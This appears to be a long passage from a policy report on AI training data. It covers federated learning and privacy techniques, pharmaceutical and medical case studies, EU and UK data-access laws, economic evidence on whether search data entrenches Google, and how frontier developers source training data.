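Averaging works less well when the participants' data differs, because their changes pull the model in different directions. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* cites an experiment on recognising handwritten digits in which this reduced accuracy from 98.69% to 96.29%, nearly tripling the error rate.

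The changes can also reveal something about the scans behind them, so participants often add other protections. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that decrypts data only inside itself, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chips, using an enclave slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But users have to trust the hardware, and in October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, using physical access to the machine and equipment costing under $1,000.

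Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server could add up the three hospitals' changes without seeing any one hospital's contribution. Simple sums are practical, but running a whole neural network this way is typically thousands of times slower than running it on unencrypted data.

Neither method limits what the finished model gives away. Differential privacy does, by capping the influence of each record during training and adding random noise. For any two datasets that differ by one patient, and any set of possible resulting models, it guarantees that

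P(with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(without the patient) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.5, including one patient can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

The noise makes the model less accurate. In a 2016 experiment on the same handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 90% with ε at 0.5. It was 97% with ε at 8, but e^8 is nearly 3,000, so the privacy guarantee is very weak. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

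### Brain scans from 71 sites

Glioblastoma is a brain cancer so rare that no single hospital sees enough varied cases to train a reliable model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used federated learning to train a model that outlines these tumours on MRI scans. The study covered 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, although six sites supplied only test cases.

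The team started from a model trained on 231 public cases. They scored its outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A perfect match scores 1, and the public model averaged 0.66. After federated training, the score for the tumour core, the part surgeons try to remove, was 33% higher on scans the participating sites had held back and 27% higher at the six sites that took no part in training. For the whole tumour, the gain was 16% in both tests, though the study's abstract gives 23%.

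Most of the benefit came from the early participants. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, did about as well on unseen scans as the final one. Its outlines already matched the reference outlines about as closely as experts' outlines match each other, so there was little room to improve.

The final model was also not significantly better than an ensemble of models that the four largest sites had trained separately, each starting from the public model. This suggests that a few well-run cancer centres could have achieved most of the gain without the other sites, though they would still have had to share their models with each other.

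Taking part was a lot of work. Security officers at the hospitals questioned the organisers, and each site had to convert its scans to a common format and outline the tumours under a shared protocol. The team discovered errors in one site's outlines only after training had finished. Pati and colleagues say such problems are harder to track down when the data stays at the site, and expect coordination to remain "a huge roadblock" without automated tools.

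### Drug companies that train together

Drug companies compete directly, so they are a harder test of whether federated learning can overcome the fear of helping a rival. In MELLODDY, a project under the EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative, ten of them jointly trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements covering over 21 million compounds. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* explains that the platform cryptographically combined the companies' model updates after every training step.

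*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies got better models by training jointly than by training alone, but the gains were small. Joint training closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score on one measure of accuracy, and 2% on another. At 4%, a model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.712. Joint training also widened the range of compounds about which the companies could make confident predictions, by a median of 12%. Large drug companies already have huge archives of such tests, which may be why their rivals' data added so little.

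A newer project filled a clearer gap in the public data. OpenFold3 is an open model that, like DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs. The Protein Data Bank now has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris is a Berlin company that sells federated-learning software. It organised a project in which AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures, roughly tripling the drug-related data. Apheris reports these results on 1,056 private structures that the companies had held back:

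| Share of structures predicted well | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the drug molecule | 28.9% | 46.8% |
| Contacts between drug and protein | 35.6% | 52.1% |

The new model also beat the best public model by about 10 percentage points on position and 11 on contacts. It did better than any model trained further on one company's structures alone, but Apheris doesn't say by how much, so it's unclear how much the companies gained by training a model together. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the results may not carry over to other companies' drugs.

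This is better evidence than AlphaFold that private archives can improve a model. The members seem to agree, since three of the five have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, on how tightly drugs bind to proteins.

None of these companies would pool their data, so nobody knows how much better a pooled model would have been. The difference was small where researchers could try both federated and pooled training. *Federation of toxicological data resources for in silico New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* reports comparable results on chemical safety data, and members of the brain-tumour team had earlier found almost identical performance in simulations.

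### Splitting a model by data source

Federated learning protects data during training, but whoever controls the finished model decides how to use it. A hospital might be glad to help diagnose cancer and unwilling to help an insurer set prices. Trask and Strahm want to give it that choice through attribution-based control, which sets two criteria for an AI system:

1. Data owners can control which specific predictions their data supports.
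2. Users can control which data sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

Ordinary training rules out both because it blends every source into the same parameters. OpenMined compares this to addition, since a total of 7 could come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. The proposed solution is to keep what a model learns from each source in a separate part. For example, a general model could look up facts in databases run by their owners, or each owner could train its own section of the model.

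The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, built a working example of separately trained sections. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the method:

1. The developer trains a public model, in this case with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates one component of the network, called an expert, and trains the duplicate on its own data. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen. Since all the owners train alongside the same frozen model, their experts can later work together.
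3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that represents its kind of data.
4. The developer puts all the experts into one model. A router compares each token with the lists and sends it to the four experts that match best.

The developer can withdraw a source by deleting its expert and its list, without retraining the model. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

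With seven added data sources, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of merging models. That is a 24% improvement on the public model, although the paper's headline figure is 41%. About half of the improvement came from mathematics and code, where the public model did very poorly. Some of it may also come from FlexOlmo's size, since it uses 20 billion parameters on each token and the public model uses 7 billion.

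In a smaller experiment with three added sources, the team also trained ordinary models on the pooled data:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled, with the same training compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled, with all the data and twice the compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from full pooling. But most of the "closed" data was a stand-in for data that owners actually withhold. It included news articles from a public web crawl and old Reddit posts, and Ai2 had copies of all of it. The experiment shows that the method works, but it doesn't show whether newspapers or hospitals would agree to take part.

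FlexOlmo meets the second criterion better than the first. A user can leave out an expert, but once an owner has handed one over, the owner can't control how anyone with the file uses it. To approve each use, the owner would have to run the expert on its own computers. FlexOlmo chooses experts separately at each of its 32 layers, so it might have to contact the owners 32 times for every token. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take more than five minutes.

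### Is the technology ready?

Trask and Strahm call the privacy infrastructure "technically mature" and compare its performance overhead to that of HTTPS, which encrypts web pages on their way to a browser. That is a high standard, since Google reported in 2010 that such encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processing load on its servers.

Enclaves come fairly close to HTTPS in overhead. The other methods don't, unless developers use them sparingly. Trask and Strahm suggest using homomorphic encryption only to combine the parts of a model, which takes far less computation than running the whole model under encryption. But they also call for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024, a leading method took up to 15 minutes to produce one such proof for a 13-billion-parameter language model. The main drawback of differential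 privacy is reduced accuracy, a problem HTTPS doesn't have.

OpenMined, Trask's own organisation, is more cautious in its research paper. It lists three assumptions that still "require empirical validation": that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from what is specific to a source, that the specific part can be divided by owner, and that the pieces can be recombined efficiently. FlexOlmo supports the last two for eight sources, but the plan would have to work for many thousands. The separate technologies exist, and some are in commercial use, but the full system Trask and Strahm describe is still a research project.

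### Credit, leaks and payment

Even when a model is divided by source, it is hard to tell whose data deserves the credit. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and each of the seven specialised models scored lower, but FlexOlmo, which combines them, scored 70.8. The improvement came from the combination, so no owner could show that it was due to their data. The router's choices show which experts processed a token, not how much each one improved the answer. General skills such as grammar or reasoning are even harder to attribute, because a model learns them from nearly all its training data. OpenMined argues that such skills need no attribution because nobody owns English grammar. That is reasonable for grammar, but less so for a skill like diagnosis, which a model might learn from the records of a thousand hospitals.

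Models can also reproduce their training data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data and let it try ten times to continue each one. It closely reproduced 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on the mathematics. The team considers this acceptable for some owners and recommends differential privacy for sensitive data. If the same rate applied to a million patient files, about 7,000 would be recoverable. The true rate could be much lower or higher, depending on how often the model trains on each file and how distinctive the text is.

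Data that stays with its owner still has to be compatible with other owners' data. Marti Head of the drug company Amgen says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that companies often produce data on antibodies and similar drugs under different conditions and in different formats, which limits how well a model works across companies. The MELLODDY partners first had to convert their chemical structures to a standard form. For a company with disorganized data, preparing it may be a bigger obstacle than the risk of sharing it.

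Owners may also find the payments too small to matter. Trask and Strahm compare them to the royalties musicians earn each time someone plays a song. If AI companies set aside $2 billion a year for a million organisations, each would receive $2,000 on average, a tenth of the $20,000 allowed for legal and ethical review in the earlier example of a hospital with 100,000 old notes. Owners of rare and valuable data would get more, but they could probably negotiate a good price without the new system.

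In the drug companies' projects, contributors get a better model instead of a royalty. Members of the Apheris network own the models they train, and Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its AI tools in return for training on their data. Epic similarly limits access to its Cosmos database to contributors. The incentive is strong when contributors all need the same specialised tool, but much weaker for a general chatbot, which a steelmaker can pay to use without contributing any data.

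### Governments that require or pay for access

Governments can avoid some of these problems by making access compulsory or paying for it. A court can also order one company to share, as an American judge did in 2025 with some of Google's search data, but the programmes below cover whole sectors.

The most ambitious scheme for this is the European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, which include research and training AI. Applicants will need a permit from a national authority and will work inside a secure computing system. They may take out only results that contain no personal data, so a model that had memorised patient records would have to stay inside. Patients will be able to opt out. These rules start to apply in March 2029 for most data and in 2031 for some kinds, including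 genetic data, so the law has not yet opened any records to AI developers. Finland has run a similar permit system since 2020, and researchers there have complained about fees and delays.

The EU Data Act covers connected products such as cars, tractors and factory machines. Since September 2025, their users have had a right to the data the products generate and can have it passed to another company. That company may not use the data to build a competing product, which removes one of the manufacturers' reasons to resist. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can get the data directly where feasible. This rule is less than three months old, too recent to usefully measure its effect. The EU's Data Union Strategy, a policy plan from November 2025, doesn't force companies to share anything, but it promises "data labs" that would help them find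 and combine data for AI.

Britain's National Data Library covers data that the government already holds. The government has committed more than £100 million to it and announced pilot projects in early 2026 with the National Archives and the Met Office, the national weather service. An older British system, OpenSAFELY, runs researchers' code on family doctors' records and releases only summary results. In 2020 a team used it to study the risk of dying from Covid-19 among 17 million adults. Training a large AI model in such a system would need much more computing power than that statistical analysis did.

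China has tried to create a market for data. A December 2022 policy separated the rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it, so that a company can trade in data without settling who owns it. Since January 2024, companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. The National Data Administration, a government agency, estimated that data sales passed 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2024, with a little over 30 billion yuan of that going through official exchanges. The estimate covers data sold for any purpose, so it doesn't show how much was used to train AI systems. The agency also has an interest in a high figure, because the government's plan for 2024 to 2026 set a target of doubling the trade.

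Compulsory access can force an unwilling holder to share data, which no privacy technology can do, but it can't by itself improve the records. The European health law is unusual in also trying to improve them. It requires makers of patient-record software to support a common European format, starting with patient summaries and prescriptions in 2029.

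## Does having more data give a firm better products?

Lawmakers who force a company to share data assume that the data gives it an advantage. Economists have tested this mostly on web search, where Google handles about 90% of the world's queries and records what people click. They have found that extra data improves search results, mainly for unusual queries, but they have much less evidence that better results win users.

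### The data feedback loop and diminishing returns

In a data feedback loop, more users give a firm more data, the data improves its product, and the better product attracts more users. Suppose a search engine gains 1,000 users, and their data improves its results enough to attract another 100. If each new group attracts a tenth as many users as it contains, the total gain is 1,000 + 100 + 10 and so on, or about 1,111 users. If each group attracts half as many, the total gain is 2,000. If each attracts a group as large as itself, the growth won't stop until the engine has taken the whole market.

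The loop's strength therefore depends on how much the product improves with new data and how many people switch to a better product. If either effect is small, the loop soon fades.

Diminishing returns limit how much new data can do. For many statistical estimates, the error falls with the square root of the number of records, so it takes four times as much data to halve the error. Suppose that for a certain query, 55% of the people who see page A click on it, and 45% of those who see page B do. A search engine has to estimate these rates from its records. The typical error is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of people who have seen the page:

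| Records for each page | Typical error in the click rate | Chance of ranking the worse page first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 percentage points | 24% |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 1.2% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | Practically zero |
| 25,000 | 0.3 points | Practically zero |

On a rare query, a small search engine might have 25 records for each page, while a rival with ten times its data would have 250. The small engine will then rank the worse page first about a quarter of the time, and the rival almost never will. On a common query, where the small engine has 2,500 records for each page and the rival has 25,000, both will get the order right.

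Large amounts of data can still help separate pages that are almost equally good. If the true click rates were 50.5% and 49.5%, an engine with 2,500 records would choose the worse page 24% of the time, and one with 25,000 about 1% of the time. But a wrong choice would now lose one click in a hundred instead of ten. A company with billions of searches might find these errors worth correcting, though few users would notice.

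### More users, longer histories and more data on each user

A firm can have more data because it has more users or products, has kept its records longer, or knows more about each user. These don't all have the same effect on its products.

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for each product. The forecasts improved as a product's sales history got longer, with diminishing returns. Adding similar products to learn from made almost no difference in most categories, although in theory it should also reduce the error. Forecasts also improved over the years independently of both factors, probably because Amazon adopted better models.

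A rival that sold the same headphones for a few years could therefore build a similar sales history, however many other products Amazon sold. But the study compared numbers of products and weeks, not customers, so it doesn't show what a shop with few customers would be missing. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and the company benefits from the finding that its huge range of products gives it little advantage in data.

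Longer histories seem to matter less in search. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied what happened when search engines, under pressure from policymakers, changed how long they stored past searches. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, Bing cut its storage period from 18 months to 6, and Yahoo cut its period from 13 months to 3 before raising it to 18. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that shorter storage made search less accurate, judging by the traffic the engines sent to other websites.

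The difference from Amazon makes sense because a weekly forecast gains only 52 observations a year, while a common query can gain thousands in a day. Deleting two thirds of a search engine's 25,000 records for a page would raise the typical error in the earlier example from 0.3 to about 0.5 percentage points. Results for rare queries would worsen more, but a measure based on overall traffic might not show it.

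The changes in storage were also modest. Microsoft's new policy mainly meant deleting the IP address attached to each search sooner, and a search engine can record which results people click without identifying them. Chiou and Tucker had no outside funding for the paper, though Google had funded some of Tucker's other research.

Data from many users can be more valuable to a firm that also has more data on each user. Schäfer and Sapi, in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that Yahoo's results for a query improved as more people searched for it. In *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they report that a search engine learns faster from many users when it has more data on each one.

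Some people who search for "jaguar" want the car and others want the animal. A search engine with no data about these users can't separate the two groups' clicks. With data on who has recently looked at car reviews, it can learn from each group separately and show new users the results that suited similar people. Two engines with the same number of users could therefore improve at different speeds if one has more data on each user. Schäfer and Sapi warn that studies that count only users may underestimate the advantage of more data.

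### Rare queries

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, compared Google and Bing with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. They collected the three engines' results for the same queries and asked people to rate them without knowing which engine each set came from.

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for some types of query, but worse overall because of rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the data. Google's algorithm may have been better at handling rare queries, so Cliqz also ran an experiment for the researchers in which it kept its own algorithm the same and varied only the amount of user data. The results supported the view that Cliqz did worse because it lacked data.

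The researchers compared unpersonalized search results, so they did not measure any advantage Google gets from knowing people's search histories. Cliqz, which supplied much of the data, also had an interest in showing that small search engines needed more data.

The best measurements of how quickly the returns to data diminish come from Bing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year. They measured how often users clicked the top result as the number of searches for each query grew.

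Allcott and colleagues counted only the changes in the click rate that came from Bing replacing its top result with another page, because click rates also change over time as people's interest changes. When a story is new, many people who search for it click to read about it, but later searchers may only want to check a date and not click at all.

The click rate rose roughly logarithmically with the number of searches for a query. According to the fitted equation, each tenfold increase in searches raises the click rate by between 1.4 and 2 percentage points. More data therefore always helps, but each gain of the same size takes ten times as many additional searches as the last. Going from 1 search to 10 takes 9 more searches, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000.

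Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing users would click the top result in 24.8% of searches, instead of 23.5%, if Bing had Google's data as well as its own. They assume that popular queries follow the same pattern as new ones, and they call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

Bing is already large, with about 11% of the US desktop search market. A company with a thousandth of Bing's data would gain several times as much as Bing from Google's records, if the logarithmic pattern holds that far. More of its users' queries would also be new to it. Even on Bing, queries made fewer than 100 times a year account for 38.7% of searches. This share is higher on a smaller engine, because a query that reaches Bing a few hundred times may reach a small rival once.

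### Do better results win users?

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose a search engine. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google, and tracked their searches with a browser extension. The table shows what Google users did when the researchers gave them different reasons to try Bing.

| What Google users were asked to do | Result |
|---|---|
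| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $10, then choose again | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no later reminder | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing two months later |

Most people preferred Google when they had to choose, but many who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected. Among people who kept Bing after the two-day offer, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

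To test how much quality matters, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page for some users for two weeks. These users rated Bing's results lower, but when they chose a search engine again, Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among other users. The difference was not statistically significant, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points.

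Reversing a page of results does far more damage than a lack of data would, so this is a sign that the second half of the feedback loop is weak. Allcott and colleagues combined it with their estimates from Bing's logs to predict how different policies would affect a market containing only Google and Bing:

| Policy | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | None |
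| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | A loss of $72.91 |

The data feedback loop increased the effect of each policy on market shares by only about 1%. For the engine that gains 1,000 users, the extra data would attract about 10 more.

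In 2020, Britain's competition authority described a "catch 22" in which persuading people to try other search engines would achieve little until those engines had enough data to improve. Allcott and colleagues tested this by simulating a market in which users know how good each engine is and always choose the one they prefer. Google's share fell to 75.7%, and adding data sharing reduced it only to 75.6%.

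These results apply to Bing, which already has a lot of data, and to people searching on desktop computers. They don't show what data would do for a small engine or an AI chatbot that searches the web. The simulation also leaves out other improvements Bing might make over several years if it had more data, and any steps Google might take to protect its position. When Allcott and colleagues assumed that users react to quality as strongly as the experiment allowed, data sharing had a larger effect, but still a small one compared with removing inertia and mistaken beliefs.

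Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, another had consulted for Google in litigation, and the search logs came from Bing.

The studies of Cliqz and Bing are therefore compatible. More data can make a small engine's results noticeably better on rare queries without drawing people away from Google, because most of them never compare the two. This would also explain why Google reportedly pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, even though most people would choose it anyway.

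### Young firms and government data

A start-up may gain more from data than Amazon or Bing does. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI start-ups for *The role of data for AI startup growth* and found that those with training data other firms could not get were more likely to have raised venture capital.

This shows that investors value such data, or something correlated with it, but it doesn't show that the data made the products better. For example, a capable founding team may find it easier both to raise money and to persuade a hospital or bank to share its records.

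*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides stronger evidence that data itself makes a difference. It studies Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software to the police. These companies often get access to surveillance video, which they can use to improve software for other customers too. The researchers used the local police force's capacity to record video to estimate how much came with each contract.

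They then compared each firm's output before and after it won a contract. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms whose contracts came with little data. Both groups had won police contracts, so the money and prestige of a contract can't easily explain the difference. But a police force with many cameras may also be a more demanding customer, and its supplier might learn from meeting those demands as well as from the video.

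The gains may have been large because the firms had no good substitute for the data. A young company can't film millions of people in the street, while Bing already has billions of searches. The studies also measure different kinds of success. Beraja and colleagues counted new software products, so their results show that data helped firms enter new markets, but not how accurate the software was or whether it drove out competitors.

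### Orders to share Google's search data

Despite the mixed evidence, authorities in the United States and the EU have ordered Google to share search data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through the contracts that made it the default search engine. In September 2025, he ordered it to share proprietary search data with competitors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*. The order covers part of Google's index of web pages and some data on how users interact with its results, but not its advertising data.

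Judge Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement. If Allcott and colleagues are right, he chose a remedy that would barely change Google's market share over one that could change it a great deal. But in their simulation, making Bing the default everywhere would also leave many people with a search engine they liked less, which may be a reason for caution.

Both the government and Google have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. State governments have asked for a ban on paying for default placement. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to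 MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the US government and Google asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing over how to carry out the existing order. In October, Google told the trial court that some of the enforcers' proposals went beyond what the court had ordered.

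In the EU, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large online platforms, requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines on fair terms. Google must first anonymise searchers' personal data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* justifies this requirement with the feedback loop, in which Google uses its wealth of user data to improve its search engine, which strengthens its position.

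Google began to offer a dataset of search queries in March 2024, but few rivals wanted it. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It released the data every three months, when the records were on average four and a half months old.

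According to the European Commission, Google's filter removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The share of searches removed would have been smaller, because people repeat common queries. But the filter removed the rare queries that a small engine most needs help with and kept the common ones that such an engine can already answer well.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for a more useful dataset. The main changes are:

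| | Google's earlier offer | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rare queries | Removed unless 30 signed-in users had made them | Kept unless they contain rare terms or are unusually long, or the user's group is too small |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as is feasible, but at least 7 days old |
| Location | Country | Smaller regions |
| Access | Up to 3 years | Up to 5 years |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Included |
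| Price | Google wanted it to reflect the data's value | Google's extra cost of sharing, plus a return on the capital used |

To qualify, a company must have run a search engine in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. The rules therefore help established small engines and well-funded newcomers, but not startups with little money.

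Google has until January 2027 to set its prices and begin sharing. It challenged the order at the EU's General Court in September 2026 and, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), asked the court to suspend the order. The Commission did not fine Google, because this type of decision sets out how to comply with the law and doesn't rule on whether a company has broken it.

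### Google's objections

Google's main public objection is privacy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the EU order would give unfamiliar companies access to Europeans' searches without proper anonymisation or users' consent, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). He also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security.

Search data can reveal who people are even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia because her searches mentioned her town and people who shared her surname.

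The EU rules make it much harder to identify people from their searches. Google has to separate each query from the same person's other queries, and remove names, passwords, street addresses and other rare terms. Each user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

Removing rare terms loses less data than removing rare queries. A search for "waterproof boots for wide feet Lyon" might occur only once, but it contains only ordinary words, so it could stay in the dataset. But separating each person's queries means that rivals receive no search histories, so they can't get the faster learning that Schäfer and Sapi found when Yahoo knew more about its users.

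Privacy specialists were cautious about the proposals that preceded the final rules. In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the Commission for relying on rules of thumb, which lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. In a letter from its chair (Talus, 2026), the European Data Protection Board welcomed parts of the plan. But it warned that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases and asked the Commission to monitor them closely.

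The Commission replies that contracts and audits deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate system, may not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before receiving any data and every year afterwards. These controls would deter a legitimate company from misusing the data but couldn't reverse a leak.

Google also has a commercial reason to prefer strong privacy filters, since they make the data less useful to its rivals. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that markets itself on privacy, asks who will check the figures Google reports on its own filters and costs. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that the companies receiving the data face outside audits, but Google does not.

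The other major objection is that rivals would free-ride, copying Google's work instead of doing their own. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified in the American case in 2025 that the government's data-sharing proposals would let competitors reverse-engineer Google's technology. If they could, Google might have less reason to invest in better results.

An episode from 2011 shows how this could happen. Google's engineers made about 100 nonsense queries return unrelated pages, then searched for them in Microsoft's browser and clicked on those pages. Within weeks, Bing was showing the same pages for several of the queries. Microsoft said clicks were only one of many signals it used. But for a query nobody else had made, Bing had almost no information except clicks on Google's top result, which Google had chosen.

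Free-riding is a bigger problem for rare queries, because that is where rivals benefit most from Google's data and where learning from clicks is most like copying. The EU rules forbid recipients of the data from systematically replicating Google's results, and the seven-day delay and five-year limit encourage them to build their own technology. An auditor may still find it hard to tell whether an engine has learned what users like or what Google chose to show them.

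The Commission also points out that Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, and argues that the company will still have reasons to innovate. This seems reasonable, because Google collects the data while running a profitable search business and can keep using it after sharing it. If Google could show that the business no longer covered the cost of collecting the data, the rules would let it charge more.

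*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) examines the trade-off for small search companies that rely on a market leader's data. The data can improve their results in the early years, but a company that relies on it for too long may fail to build up its own data and skills. An engine that joined the EU scheme in 2027 would have to manage without Google's data by 2032.

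## Does control of data decide who can build frontier models?

Control of data has not so far decided who can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. OpenAI and Anthropic began without a search engine, social network or video site, yet they compete with Google, Meta and xAI, which own some of the world's largest platforms. Platform data may still give its owners an edge, and a lack of data can keep newcomers out of narrower fields such as self-driving cars.

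### What developers say they train on

The leading American developers all say that they train on data from their own users, though on different terms:

| Developer | Data from its own users or platforms | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini chats, data from other Google products, some YouTube videos | Web pages, licensed data, synthetic data |
| Meta | Public Facebook and Instagram posts, conversations with Meta AI | Public and licensed data |
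| xAI | Public posts on X, conversations with Grok | Web pages, data from contractors and other companies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations, unless the user opts out | Web pages, data from partners and paid trainers |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | Web pages, licensed and private datasets, synthetic data |

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude their business customers' data from training by default. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists, among its training data, datasets that the company acquires or generates through its business or gets directly from its workforce.

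Any developer can copy web pages with a crawler, but only Google has data on how its searchers respond to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* relays testimony from a Google engineering director that the company used search data to pretrain the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In an internal e-mail about training Gemini, an employee wrote that search signals would help give authoritative pages more weight and spam less.

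EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The data included Common Crawl, texts acquired on paper, synthetic data, some of it from unreleased models, and data from employees' use of internal models. Anthropic's own crawler collected pages for this model only from March 2024, so a long private history of crawling was apparently not essential.

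None of these documents shows how much each source contributed. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gave Anthropic's summary overall scores of C and D+ and criticised it for describing the data only at a high level. AIAL's *Gemma 4* gave two Cs to Google's summary for its family of open models. The disclosures establish that platform owners use their own data, but not that this data makes their models better.

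### Keeping rivals out

Platform owners can also try to stop rivals from using their data. Since June 2025, X has forbidden other companies to train AI models on its posts, and YouTube doesn't let outsiders download its videos for training. Such rules are hard to enforce. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4.

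Owning a platform may matter more for models that generate video. In 2025, several of the highest-rated video models came from Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which all own large video platforms. However, OpenAI's Sora 2 competed with them. Google and ByteDance also had plenty of chips and money, which could help explain their models' ratings, and none of the three platform owners has published a comparison of models trained with and without its own videos.

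Google has unusual power over websites as well. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler with little to lose, but one that blocks Google's main crawler may disappear from search results. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) points to a separate control that lets publishers opt out of having their pages used to train the Gemini models behind its assistant. Google's description of that control does not mention AI Overviews. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to publishers' pages and YouTube videos.

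Newcomers face another handicap because many websites that were once open now refuse crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured the effect in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on web data with and without the pages of owners who had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those pages made almost no difference to general knowledge, but it hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research when major publishers were among those excluded. Larger models might lose more because they can memorise more of the details that only a few sites publish.

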